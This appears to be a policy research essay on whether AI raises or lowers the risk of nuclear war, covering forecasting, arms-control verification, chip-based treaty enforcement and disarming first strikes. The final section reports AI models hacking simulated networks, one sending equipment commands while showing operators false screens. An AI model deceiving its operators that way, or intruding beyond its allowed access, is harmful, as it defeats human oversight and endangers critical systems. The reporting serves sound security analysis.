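FutureEval includes questions on geopolitics and nuclear risks, but the examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) are mostly ordinary, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring bot contest ended in "no", and Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to things staying as they are. That advice is sensible for a contest with hundreds of questions, but a government worried about war most needs to know when things will change.

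A government also needs to know what its own choices would change. A president deciding whether to send warships towards Taiwan has to compare China's likely response if they go with its response if they stay. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions of this kind around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A year later, experts there thought that AI had probably improved but still trailed the best superforecasters. To study cause and effect, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they cannot do with a real crisis.

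Much of AI's advantage in forecasting comes from research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Such research works when the evidence is public, but the point at which a leader would give in may not appear in any document, and the leader may not know it before the crisis.

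A government's AI might forecast better than the contests suggest, because the government could also give it intercepted messages and satellite images. But accurate forecasts help only if leaders act on them, and de Neufville thinks learning how to use forecasts may be harder than producing them. The United States bombed Iran in 2025 even though US intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

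### Untestable forecasts and deliberate deception

Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even superintelligence could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year. He argues that the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe, and that small differences among them can change it. AI could still estimate probabilities, perhaps with better simulations. But there are no real data for testing forecasts of events such as a nuclear war between two particular states, so it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better than the old ones or badly misleading.

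Even if twenty nuclear crises passed without a war, we could not tell whether the risk of war in each was 5 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of avoiding war in all twenty would be 36 per cent at the higher risk and 82 per cent at the lower. A Metaculus bot, by contrast, can be tested on hundreds of questions in a few months.

Human advisers have the same problem, and leaders listen to them anyway. So Fearon's objection gives governments a reason to distrust confident forecasts from any source, but not to prefer human ones. Leo Keay argues that prediction is the wrong test in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He wants AI to explore many more ways a crisis could escalate than human staff have time to consider, and to expose assumptions that planners have not noticed. A warning that a blockade could lead to nuclear use by an unexpected route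 might be useful even if nobody could say how likely that route was.

Bluffing is a more serious obstacle to Kreps's plan than complexity. A shared simulation of a crisis over Taiwan would need to include how much each government was willing to lose, and each would gain by exaggerating, as it does in ordinary diplomacy. Fearon cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Roughly, if a rule can choose among three or more outcomes based on what people say they want, then either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by lying. Honesty is still possible in particular disputes, but the theorem means that AGI cannot invent a procedure that guarantees it in all of them.

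Governments could try to use AI to infer a rival's intentions without asking. This would help most in nuclear brinkmanship, because two sides that knew which of them would yield first could settle at once. But the rival can use AI too. A system that predicts how an opponent will interpret a troop movement can help a government reassure that opponent, but it can also find the bluff the opponent is most likely to believe. Kreps recognises that China might keep its crisis models secret for this reason.

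Rendall and colleagues add that AGI could allow large-scale deception and propaganda, including by third parties who want two other states to fight. If leaders stopped trusting messages and recordings because AI could easily fake them, they would have to show their resolve in riskier ways, such as mobilising troops.

### The abundance argument

AGI might also give states less to fight over, as the engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). The title refers to futures in which almost everyone is better off than today. When two states divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only if the other loses. But if AI is about to multiply that stock a thousandfold, each can become far richer without taking anything from the other.

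Drexler measures the benefit of resources by their logarithm, which means that every doubling is worth the same. Suppose A and B each hold half of a stock of 1:

| Outcome for A | A's resources | A's gain over today (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's stock | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% of today's stock | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 10% of a stock of 1,000 | 100 | 5.30 |
| Half of a stock of 1,000 | 500 | 6.91 |
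| 90% of a stock of 1,000 | 900 | 7.50 |

Growth matters far more here than shares do. A would be much better off with a tenth of the larger stock than with nearly all of today's. Suppose A could try to seize 90 per cent of the larger stock, but failure would destroy the growth and leave A where it is today. The attempt would make sense only if the chance of failure were below about 8 per cent.

The result changes if a failed attempt leaves the growth intact. If A would end up with 10 per cent of the larger stock after failing, it should accept a risk of failure of up to 27 per cent. Because differences between logarithms depend only on ratios, A would accept the same risk in a fight over today's stock, so growth does not reduce the temptation to grab in this case.

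Drexler acknowledges that a plain logarithm values every doubling equally, but he replies that people don't. Most would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. This is plausible for personal spending, but less so for governments that want resources to stay ahead of a rival. His argument is stronger where war would endanger the growth itself, as a nuclear war would by destroying the cities, power stations and factories that growth depends on.

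The argument also holds only if leaders expect the growth and treat it as one large step. If wealth grew gradually, they could still quarrel each year over that year's shares. Drexler concedes that 50 per cent growth, though large by ordinary standards, would leave strong reasons to be greedy.

### What stays scarce

Rendall and colleagues think that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they also cite Jens Jørund Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance*, which argues that AI cannot end scarcity. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will make knowledge and analysis much cheaper, while land, energy, raw materials and human time remain limited. Scarcity also comes from competition for status, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts will grow as AI meets more needs. It also predicts that work done by humans will become a luxury because machines can do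 it so cheaply. Countries may likewise keep competing for power, because growth cannot make every country the most powerful one.

Drexler accepts part of this. He thinks that great wealth would soften rivalry over status, since everyone could have a high standard of living even if large inequalities remained. But he calls the desire for power over others a continuing problem. He also acknowledges that conflicts over religion, ethnicity and old grievances could outlast the competition for resources that he thinks gave rise to them.

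The disputes most likely to lead to nuclear war are mainly of these kinds. Experts in the 2024 survey spread the risk among five conflicts, none of which is mainly about a shortage of goods. China, Taiwan and South Korea have become more than ten times richer per person since the 1950s, yet the claims to Taiwan and the division of Korea remain unresolved. Prosperity may still have helped keep the peace there, because all three now have much more to lose.

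In Fearon's model, if growth raised the cost of war from 10 to 40 for each side, the range of settlements that both preferred to war would widen from 20 to 80, even though the province was just as scarce. The benefit would be smaller for nuclear powers, because they could already lose far more in a war with each other than they might win.

Unequal growth could frighten the state that falls behind. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. Fearon answers that wealth no longer enables a state to conquer a nuclear-armed country, even one as poor as North Korea. If he is right, a nuclear power could keep its independence even if a rival became a hundred times richer. States without nuclear weapons would lack this protection, and even a nuclear power might fear losing marginal territory or influence abroad.

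The leading country could try to calm these fears by promising to share its new wealth. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that shared abundance isn't guaranteed, and that commitment problems can prevent valuable agreements. A country that controlled AGI could stop paying once it no longer needed its rival's cooperation, and the rival would know this from the start.

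## Could AI help rival states verify and keep agreements?

A state can cheat on an agreement in secret, or openly abandon it after growing stronger. AI could make secret cheating easier to detect. Some researchers hope it could also help prevent states from abandoning agreements, by enforcing promises that a government would otherwise be free to break. These uses are still mostly proposals. At the United Nations in 2025, the United States announced a proposal for an AI system to police the ban on biological weapons, but it had published no plan for the system by the end of that year.

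### Why inspections expose secrets

Arms control limits particular weapons to make rivals less afraid of each other. Each side wants evidence that the other is also keeping to the limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, which hardly disrupted the missile force.

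Most inspections reveal more than whether a state is keeping an agreement. An inspector who counts mobile missile launchers may also learn where they are hidden, which would help an attacker destroy them. A government that is keeping an agreement may therefore still refuse to prove it. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that states accepted international inspections of nuclear power plants partly because inspecting the plants revealed little about their conventional forces.

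### What AI could add to monitoring

Governments already use satellites and electronic surveillance to check treaties. AI could search far more images and sensor readings than human analysts can, looking for hidden launchers or preparations for a nuclear test. It could also compare trade records with laboratory records to find, for example, a small institute that had bought far more equipment than its published research required. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) suggests scanning public information for hints of secret biological weapons programmes.

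The value of such a system would depend on its error rates. Suppose AI examines 10,000 sites, ten of which hide a launcher. It recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of the innocent sites. It would flag nine real launchers and about 100 innocent sites, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. The list would still be useful, because analysts could study 109 sites much more closely than 10,000. But an alarm alone would be a poor basis for accusing another government of cheating, and the system would miss one launcher. That would matter little if each side had hundreds of launchers, but it would be serious under a treaty that allowed each side only ten.

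Biological weapons are harder to monitor because a germ or a fermenter may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans all relevant items unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. AI might correctly identify every fermenter in a country without revealing whether any of them belonged to a weapons programme. Few secret programmes have been confirmed, so developers would also have few examples to train the AI on and would struggle to measure how often it was wrong.

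AI might also help by checking data without revealing it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a hypothetical biological laboratory that wants to show it is not training powerful AI on dangerous data. Special hardware in its computers would examine the work and release only a statement that the laboratory had followed the rules. Like the neutron detector, this would give inspectors a narrow answer without showing them the research.

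Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts can check a neutron count against an objective standard, but nobody has a comparable measurement for whether an AI system will behave harmfully. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. An accused government could therefore dismiss an AI's finding more easily than a radiation reading.

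### The American proposal on biological weapons

The BWC has been in force since 1975 and still has no formal verification system. The United States rejected a draft system in 2001 after years of negotiation, and resisted the idea for more than two decades. So it was a surprise when Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

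Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and no plan followed. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), neither the White House nor the State Department published any details, and the American delegation brought no working paper to the convention's talks in Geneva that December. The delegation held a lunchtime event instead. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first of three questions for discussion.

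At the event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said AI could help governments fill in the reports they exchange under the convention, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect an attack early, trace its source and screen orders for DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention it when he called for new thinking on verification in his last paragraph. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided an audience member's question about how anyone would make sure that AI-assisted verification worked.

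The talks continued in 2026 without an American design for such a system. In February, states clearly agreed that the convention's next review conference, due in 2027, should set up a working group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted the group to cover only the articles that ban biological weapons and require states to get rid of them, while many other countries wanted a wider scope. In August, the United States also questioned whether the text should mention "legally-binding" measures, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports. The only working paper available when that session opened came from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

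By the end of August the negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of their draft report. The rest includes some old disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep split over export controls, in which some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse sales. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and any country can block the result. Even if the session succeeds, governments will have agreed only to discuss verification, and will still be far from having a system for it.

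Fluegel thinks critics took the technical side of Trump's proposal too seriously. He knows of no expert who expects AI to solve verification by itself, but he thinks American interest in the convention is worth encouraging because it is rare. He suggests the United States could supply poorer countries with AI tools for medical research and their reports, which would also promote American technology.

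That might win support in Washington, but it would make the tools harder for rivals to trust. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews work suggesting that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Russia and China would have similar reasons to distrust an American AI that decided which laboratories looked suspicious. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, sees an opportunity in AI-based verification but says that states must pursue it in a way that strengthens confidence and cooperation.

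### Chips that enforce promises

In a report for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Aarne and Petrie describe a technology that might prevent governments from breaking an agreement, which detection alone does not do. The technology, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would place each advanced AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors what the chip is doing. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

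Governments could use these devices in two ways. Under a verification agreement, the processor would only produce proof of what the chip had done, and other states would retaliate if a country broke the rules or stopped supplying proof. Under a ruleset agreement, the chip would block forbidden work, such as training a very large AI model that had not passed safety tests. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the participating governments, or a large share of them. A government that changed its mind could not switch the rules off by itself. It could start making unrestricted chips, but that would take time and give others a chance to react.

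Aarne and Petrie discuss two kinds of promise that are relevant to war. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state pull ahead but stop it from using its lead to threaten others, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

| Promise | How the chips could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the computing power used to train AI | Report or block training above a limit | Better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power |
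| Limit what AI can do | Confirm the results of capability tests | Developers may find ways to cheat on the tests |
| Share the best AI models | Run a new model only once rivals have a copy | Probably needs a third party that both sides trust |
| Give each bloc a veto | Let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing | Leading states would give up a large advantage |
| Develop nothing that defeats nuclear deterrents | Monitor research that AI carries out | Inspectors would have to watch a country's entire research system |
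| Deploy AI weapons only for defence | Confirm that a weapon's AI refuses to attack | The owner might swap the chip in a war, and "defence" is hard to define |

The promises that would do most to prevent nuclear war are among the hardest to enforce. A treaty can ban a known kind of missile defence, but it cannot list technologies that nobody has invented yet. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a lagging state that accepts a sovereignty guarantee now may be far poorer and weaker by the time a new threat to its deterrent appears, leaving it little power to demand protection. It would do better to insist on a balance of power while it is still strong, but that is what the leading state least wants to grant.

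Aarne and Petrie admit that even a comprehensive agreement that solved AI's other dangers might leave in place a "basic destabilizing dynamic", in which a small lead in AI can help a country build better AI faster, until its rivals can no longer catch up. The rivals may therefore want to act before that happens, which is another example of the commitment problem.

Still, an agreement could survive some temptation to cheat. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, two blocs can keep an agreement or race for dominance at the risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Suppose each bloc values the present balance at 100, winning the race at 150, losing at 0 and catastrophe at −100. If a racing bloc has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 75 per cent chance of winning if it avoids one, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 150 − 0.1 × 100, or about 91, so both blocs do better by keeping the agreement.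 But if the first to cheat would have more than about an 81 per cent chance of winning without a catastrophe, a bloc does better by cheating first.

Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce automatically, because rivals can resume the race at once if a state visibly stops complying. Under automatic enforcement, a state that secretly bypasses the restrictions on its chips may build a large lead before its rivals can respond, since their chips would still be restricted.

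### Could AGI bind a government?

States might in theory be able to use AGI to keep their agreements. Aarne and Petrie note that if AI makes up most of a country's armed forces, whoever controls that AI in effect controls the country. Two rivals could then build AI that carried out their treaty and refused any order to break it. Aarne and Petrie's own, more modest example is a drone whose AI can tell attack from defence and refuses to take part in attacks. They count it among their most speculative ideas.

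This would directly address the cause of preventive war. In the earlier example of a province disputed over ten years, attacking now is worth 390 to B. A deal that gave B 40 every year would be worth 400 if A could be held to it.

B would need to be very confident that the machine would work. If it failed after a year, B would have received 40 and could expect only about 80 more, or 120 in all. B would therefore prefer the deal to an attack only if it thought the machine had at least a 96 per cent chance of working. That threshold is lower when war is more destructive. If war did 100 of damage to each side instead of 10, a 72 per cent chance would be enough.

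Each side would first have to trust the design. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie think that flaws in a chip's physical defences could be even harder to find. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each side could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor.

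Attackers could also compromise devices at the factory. If inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand devices and an attacker slips in 1,000 compromised ones, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63 per cent. For 100 compromised devices, it is under 10 per cent. Other safeguards, such as factory cameras and chip registers, would add protection, but stealing a powerful AI model might take only one compromised device.

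Each government would also have to believe that its rival had no secret stock of ordinary chips, and that the AGI would interpret the treaty as both sides understood it. The AGI might have to judge, for example, whether destroying a missile on enemy soil before launch counts as defence, and neither side could be sure how it would decide until a crisis came. The technology is more promising for narrower pledges, such as keeping a human in control of a drone, though even there Aarne and Petrie do not know how to stop an owner from replacing the chip.

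### Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states could police AI at all. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors could not check one without exposing the other. A drone network that monitors crops could, with small changes, scout a battlefield. A cargo ship that steers itself could carry missiles, and it would lack the crew quarters that help identify a warship.

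Hardware that checks data privately is meant to avoid this dilemma, and might for simple facts, such as how much computing power a company has used. It is less helpful for establishing what the computing was for. Aarne and Petrie concede that a chip would have difficulty detecting even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments make military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union once did this with rockets, though not on purpose. In the 1960s they deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart.

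An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would create such differences deliberately. Its members might put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on special chips and develop it on separate networks, with regular audits. They would share advanced military AI only with countries that followed the same rules, much as the main nuclear exporters attach conditions to their sales.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments are big customers and could buy only from members. American chemical companies supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in lost sales.

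The plan is weak because a watermark identifies only the systems that carry one. A state could hide a weapon by leaving the mark off and calling the system civilian, so inspectors would still have to look at civilian AI. The cartel might therefore do little to help catch cheating, though it might make honest states easier to understand.

The major military powers also show little desire for firm rules. In November 2026, countries at UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the talks also require consensus.

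Vaynman and Volpe say their proposal would work only if nobody could keep a lead secret for long, cheating brought only a limited advantage, and the first state to reach AGI could not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. If governments came to believe otherwise, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any of them to sign.

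## Could AI enable a disarming nuclear first strike?

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. If AI made such an attack reliable, the country with the best AI could threaten its rivals without fearing retaliation. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen. The most detailed argument that it could happen depends on very large cost savings by the mid-2030s, and the threatened country would have many cheap ways to respond. But governments might take dangerous precautions against such a strike even if it were impossible.

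### What the attacker would have to do

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, lists six requirements for a disarming first strike, all of which an attacker would have to meet at once.

| Requirement | Why it is hard now | How AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | The rival may fire before the first warhead lands | Faster-arriving missiles, and cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning |
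| Destroy submarines | They are very quiet and have whole oceans to hide in | Satellites and underwater drones that find and follow them |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They can leave their bases and keep moving | Constant satellite surveillance |
| Destroy silos | Only a near-direct hit is sure to work | More accurate missiles |
| Intercept surviving missiles | An interceptor costs far more than a missile | Cheap interceptors, many of them in orbit |
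| Overcome the taboo on nuclear weapons | Fallout could kill tens of millions of people | Accurate, low-yield warheads that cause little fallout |

In his longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale imagines AI in the mid-2030s that does most programming and routine office work and greatly speeds up engineering, but he doesn't assume superintelligence. He thinks only the United States or China could attempt such a strike, and that either would need two to five years to prepare once its lead in AI was large enough. He assesses whether the attack is technically feasible and mostly leaves aside whether a government would order it.

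A disarming strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime, when a government would have least reason to launch one. Most of the rival's submarines would be in port and its mobile launchers in their garrisons, so only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. In a crisis, the rival would send its forces out to hide. A worried rival could also keep more submarines at sea all the time, though this is expensive.

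### The price of missiles and interceptors

Pimpale thinks the cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physics has. He compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to counter it, which strategists call the cost-exchange ratio. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would need to spend only a tenth as much as the attacker.

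That example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. In the same article, Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's.

His evidence for large savings comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, the companies would still pay for production and launches, which make up the other 31 to 51 per cent, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require large savings in manufacturing.

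Pimpale expects such savings because much of a component's price covers earlier design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost only a few thousand. His argument is convincing for specialised instruments made in small numbers but weaker for fuel, metal and test flights. He accepts that the pace of physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up development.

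Interceptors also miss. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If their misses were independent, firing four at each warhead would give a 96 per cent chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45<sup>4</sup>). But the 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 per cent. Pimpale therefore imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

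Decoys could undo much of the saving. Four interceptors at $100,000 each cost $400,000, which is still less than the missile. But suppose the missile releases nine decoys that the defender cannot distinguish from the warhead. The defender then has to fire four interceptors at each of the ten objects, which costs $4 million, and the cost advantage returns to the side with the missiles. Better AI might recognise the decoys, but its developers would need reliable data on them, and rivals could hide that data or stage misleading missile tests.

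Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this point about data in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They also said that, at present costs, a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. Fearon also expects that a state facing a near-perfect shield would try to smuggle small weapons into its rival's territory in advance. AI might help find these weapons, but the attacker could hardly be sure it had found them all.

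### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

Suppose a country has 200 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent. On average, two would survive. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.97 per cent chance of destroying each one.

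Missile defence could make up for some of these failures, which is why Pimpale considers it essential. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defence stops 90 per cent of them, the chance that any given launcher hits the attacker falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether rises to 82 per cent. But Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine escaped and fired them all, the same defence would let about 20 through.

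Real failures would probably be correlated, because the same satellites, software and assumptions would guide the whole attack. For example, the attacker's AI might have a 90 per cent chance of seeing through the rival's camouflage, in which case the attack would destroy each launcher with a probability of 99.9 per cent. In the other 10 per cent of cases, a new kind of decoy would fool the AI and that probability would fall to 90.9 per cent. The average probability for each launcher would still be 99 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 200 would now be about 74 per cent. If the decoy worked, however, about 18 launchers would survive.

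So correlation can make complete success more likely while making failure much worse. It also limits what better weapons can achieve. In this example, even perfect missiles could not raise the chance of complete success above 90 per cent unless the attacker also solved the decoy problem.

The attacker would not know these probabilities either. Fearon points out that the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it against the real target. An air force can test a missile repeatedly, but it cannot run a trial attack on Russia's submarines, trucks and silos while Russia tries to protect them. AI could run millions of simulations, but if they all left out the same decoy, their agreement would be weak evidence that the real attack would succeed.

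These calculations matter less to a leader who would accept some retaliation. Winter-Levy says that most academics in the field think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons survived, the damage would be so great that "winning" would mean little, but that American governments have long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A leader who already believed that nuclear war was coming might therefore attack without expecting to destroy every enemy weapon, and AI could make that choice more tempting long before it made a perfect strike possible.

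### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Pimpale hopes satellites could find submarines in two ways. A moving submarine can sometimes leave a wake on the surface that radar can detect, and pulses of light might reveal even a stationary one in clear weather. Satellites would see a submarine only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it once it was found.

Winter-Levy thinks this would be extremely hard. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Submarines are getting quieter, and are already so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Most underwater drones cannot travel far or communicate secretly over long distances, and rivals could sabotage sensors placed near their coasts. He cites research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least another 20 years.

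The Cold War gives some reason to be cautious about that forecast. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but the episode shows that a nuclear power can be vulnerable for years.

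AI would be more useful for finding mobile launchers. Satellites and other sensors already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and AI could quickly search it for vehicles that look and move like launchers. Even an approximate location would help, because the attacker could use fewer nuclear weapons to cover the area where a launcher might be.

The defender has simple countermeasures, such as putting nets over roads, building decoys and driving the launchers faster. Crews could also choose their routes at random so that AI couldn't predict them from past behaviour, though a satellite could still spot a launcher after it moved. Fearon relays an unusual suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep some submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, where enemy navies couldn't reach them.

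Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, believes that the problem of combining sensor data is more fundamental. In a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Herbert Lin (2025) explains Geist's argument that some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. An analyst needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and collecting more reports of doubtful quality may not supply one.

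The other part comes from theoretical computer science. Many different arrangements of forces may fit the same sensor readings. If 40 objects could each be a launcher or a decoy, there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible combinations, and each further object doubles the number. Geist argues that in the hardest cases, even with a good program that avoids checking every combination, the computing time grows too fast for any computer to finish before the launchers have moved.

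Lin notes that this result applies to the worst cases. Many real situations could be easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. Geist's argument therefore shows that AI cannot guarantee a complete picture of every battlefield, but not that it would fail against a particular country. Winter-Levy is also unsure about going that far. Still, an approximate map is much less useful to an attacker who must find every submarine than to a general who wants to destroy most of an enemy's tanks.

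AI could also help forces hide. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019) argued that misdirection technology was already beating surveillance technology. AI could coordinate decoys, false radio signals and misleading movements so that they were consistent with one another. Lin thinks the defender has an advantage in deception because it knows its own forces best. It can simulate an attack on them, find out which tricks work and keep the results secret.

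Decoys also use up an attacker's weapons. An attacker that fires two warheads at each target needs 400 warheads to strike 200 launchers. Adding 800 convincing decoys raises that to 2,000, more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side.

Pimpale replies that a country with better AI would counter these tricks faster than its rival could invent new ones. The outcome may therefore depend on timing. A rival would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and have years to respond. Winter-Levy worries more about software that suddenly gets better at analysing data a country already has, because the rival might not notice. Such an advance could briefly expose mobile launchers, but finding all the submarines would probably require new sensors. If AI went from below human level to far above it within months, these periods of vulnerability would be more dangerous, though armed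 forces would still need time to test the new system and learn to trust it.

### Hacking nuclear command and control

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command and control, and the hardest to assess. AI has improved very quickly at hacking. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

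The UK AI Security Institute has since published results from its hardest test, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 attempts, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

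AI can also attack machinery. The consulting firm Booz Allen built an isolated copy of a factory's control systems and set AI models eight attack goals. The models achieved all eight, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026). One model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Another found that it could send commands to equipment while showing false information on the operators' screens. A similar deception in a missile-warning system could delay retaliation or provoke it. However, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, so the test is better evidence of their speed than of their ability to break strong defences.

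These results show that AI can cheaply find routes through a company network that the network's builders did not foresee, but not that it can get into a network with no outside connection. A setup error in the British test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* adds that no security team was trying to stop the models and that their usual safeguards were off. A nuclear power would presumably have people watching its most important networks with the help of AI.

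American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, radio links, aircraft and bunkers. Many use different software or frequencies, so a single flaw is unlikely to disable them all. Fearon recommends much stricter air-gapping (isolation from outside networks) and using printed tables of random codes to check orders. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the weapons themselves use fairly simple technology and are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

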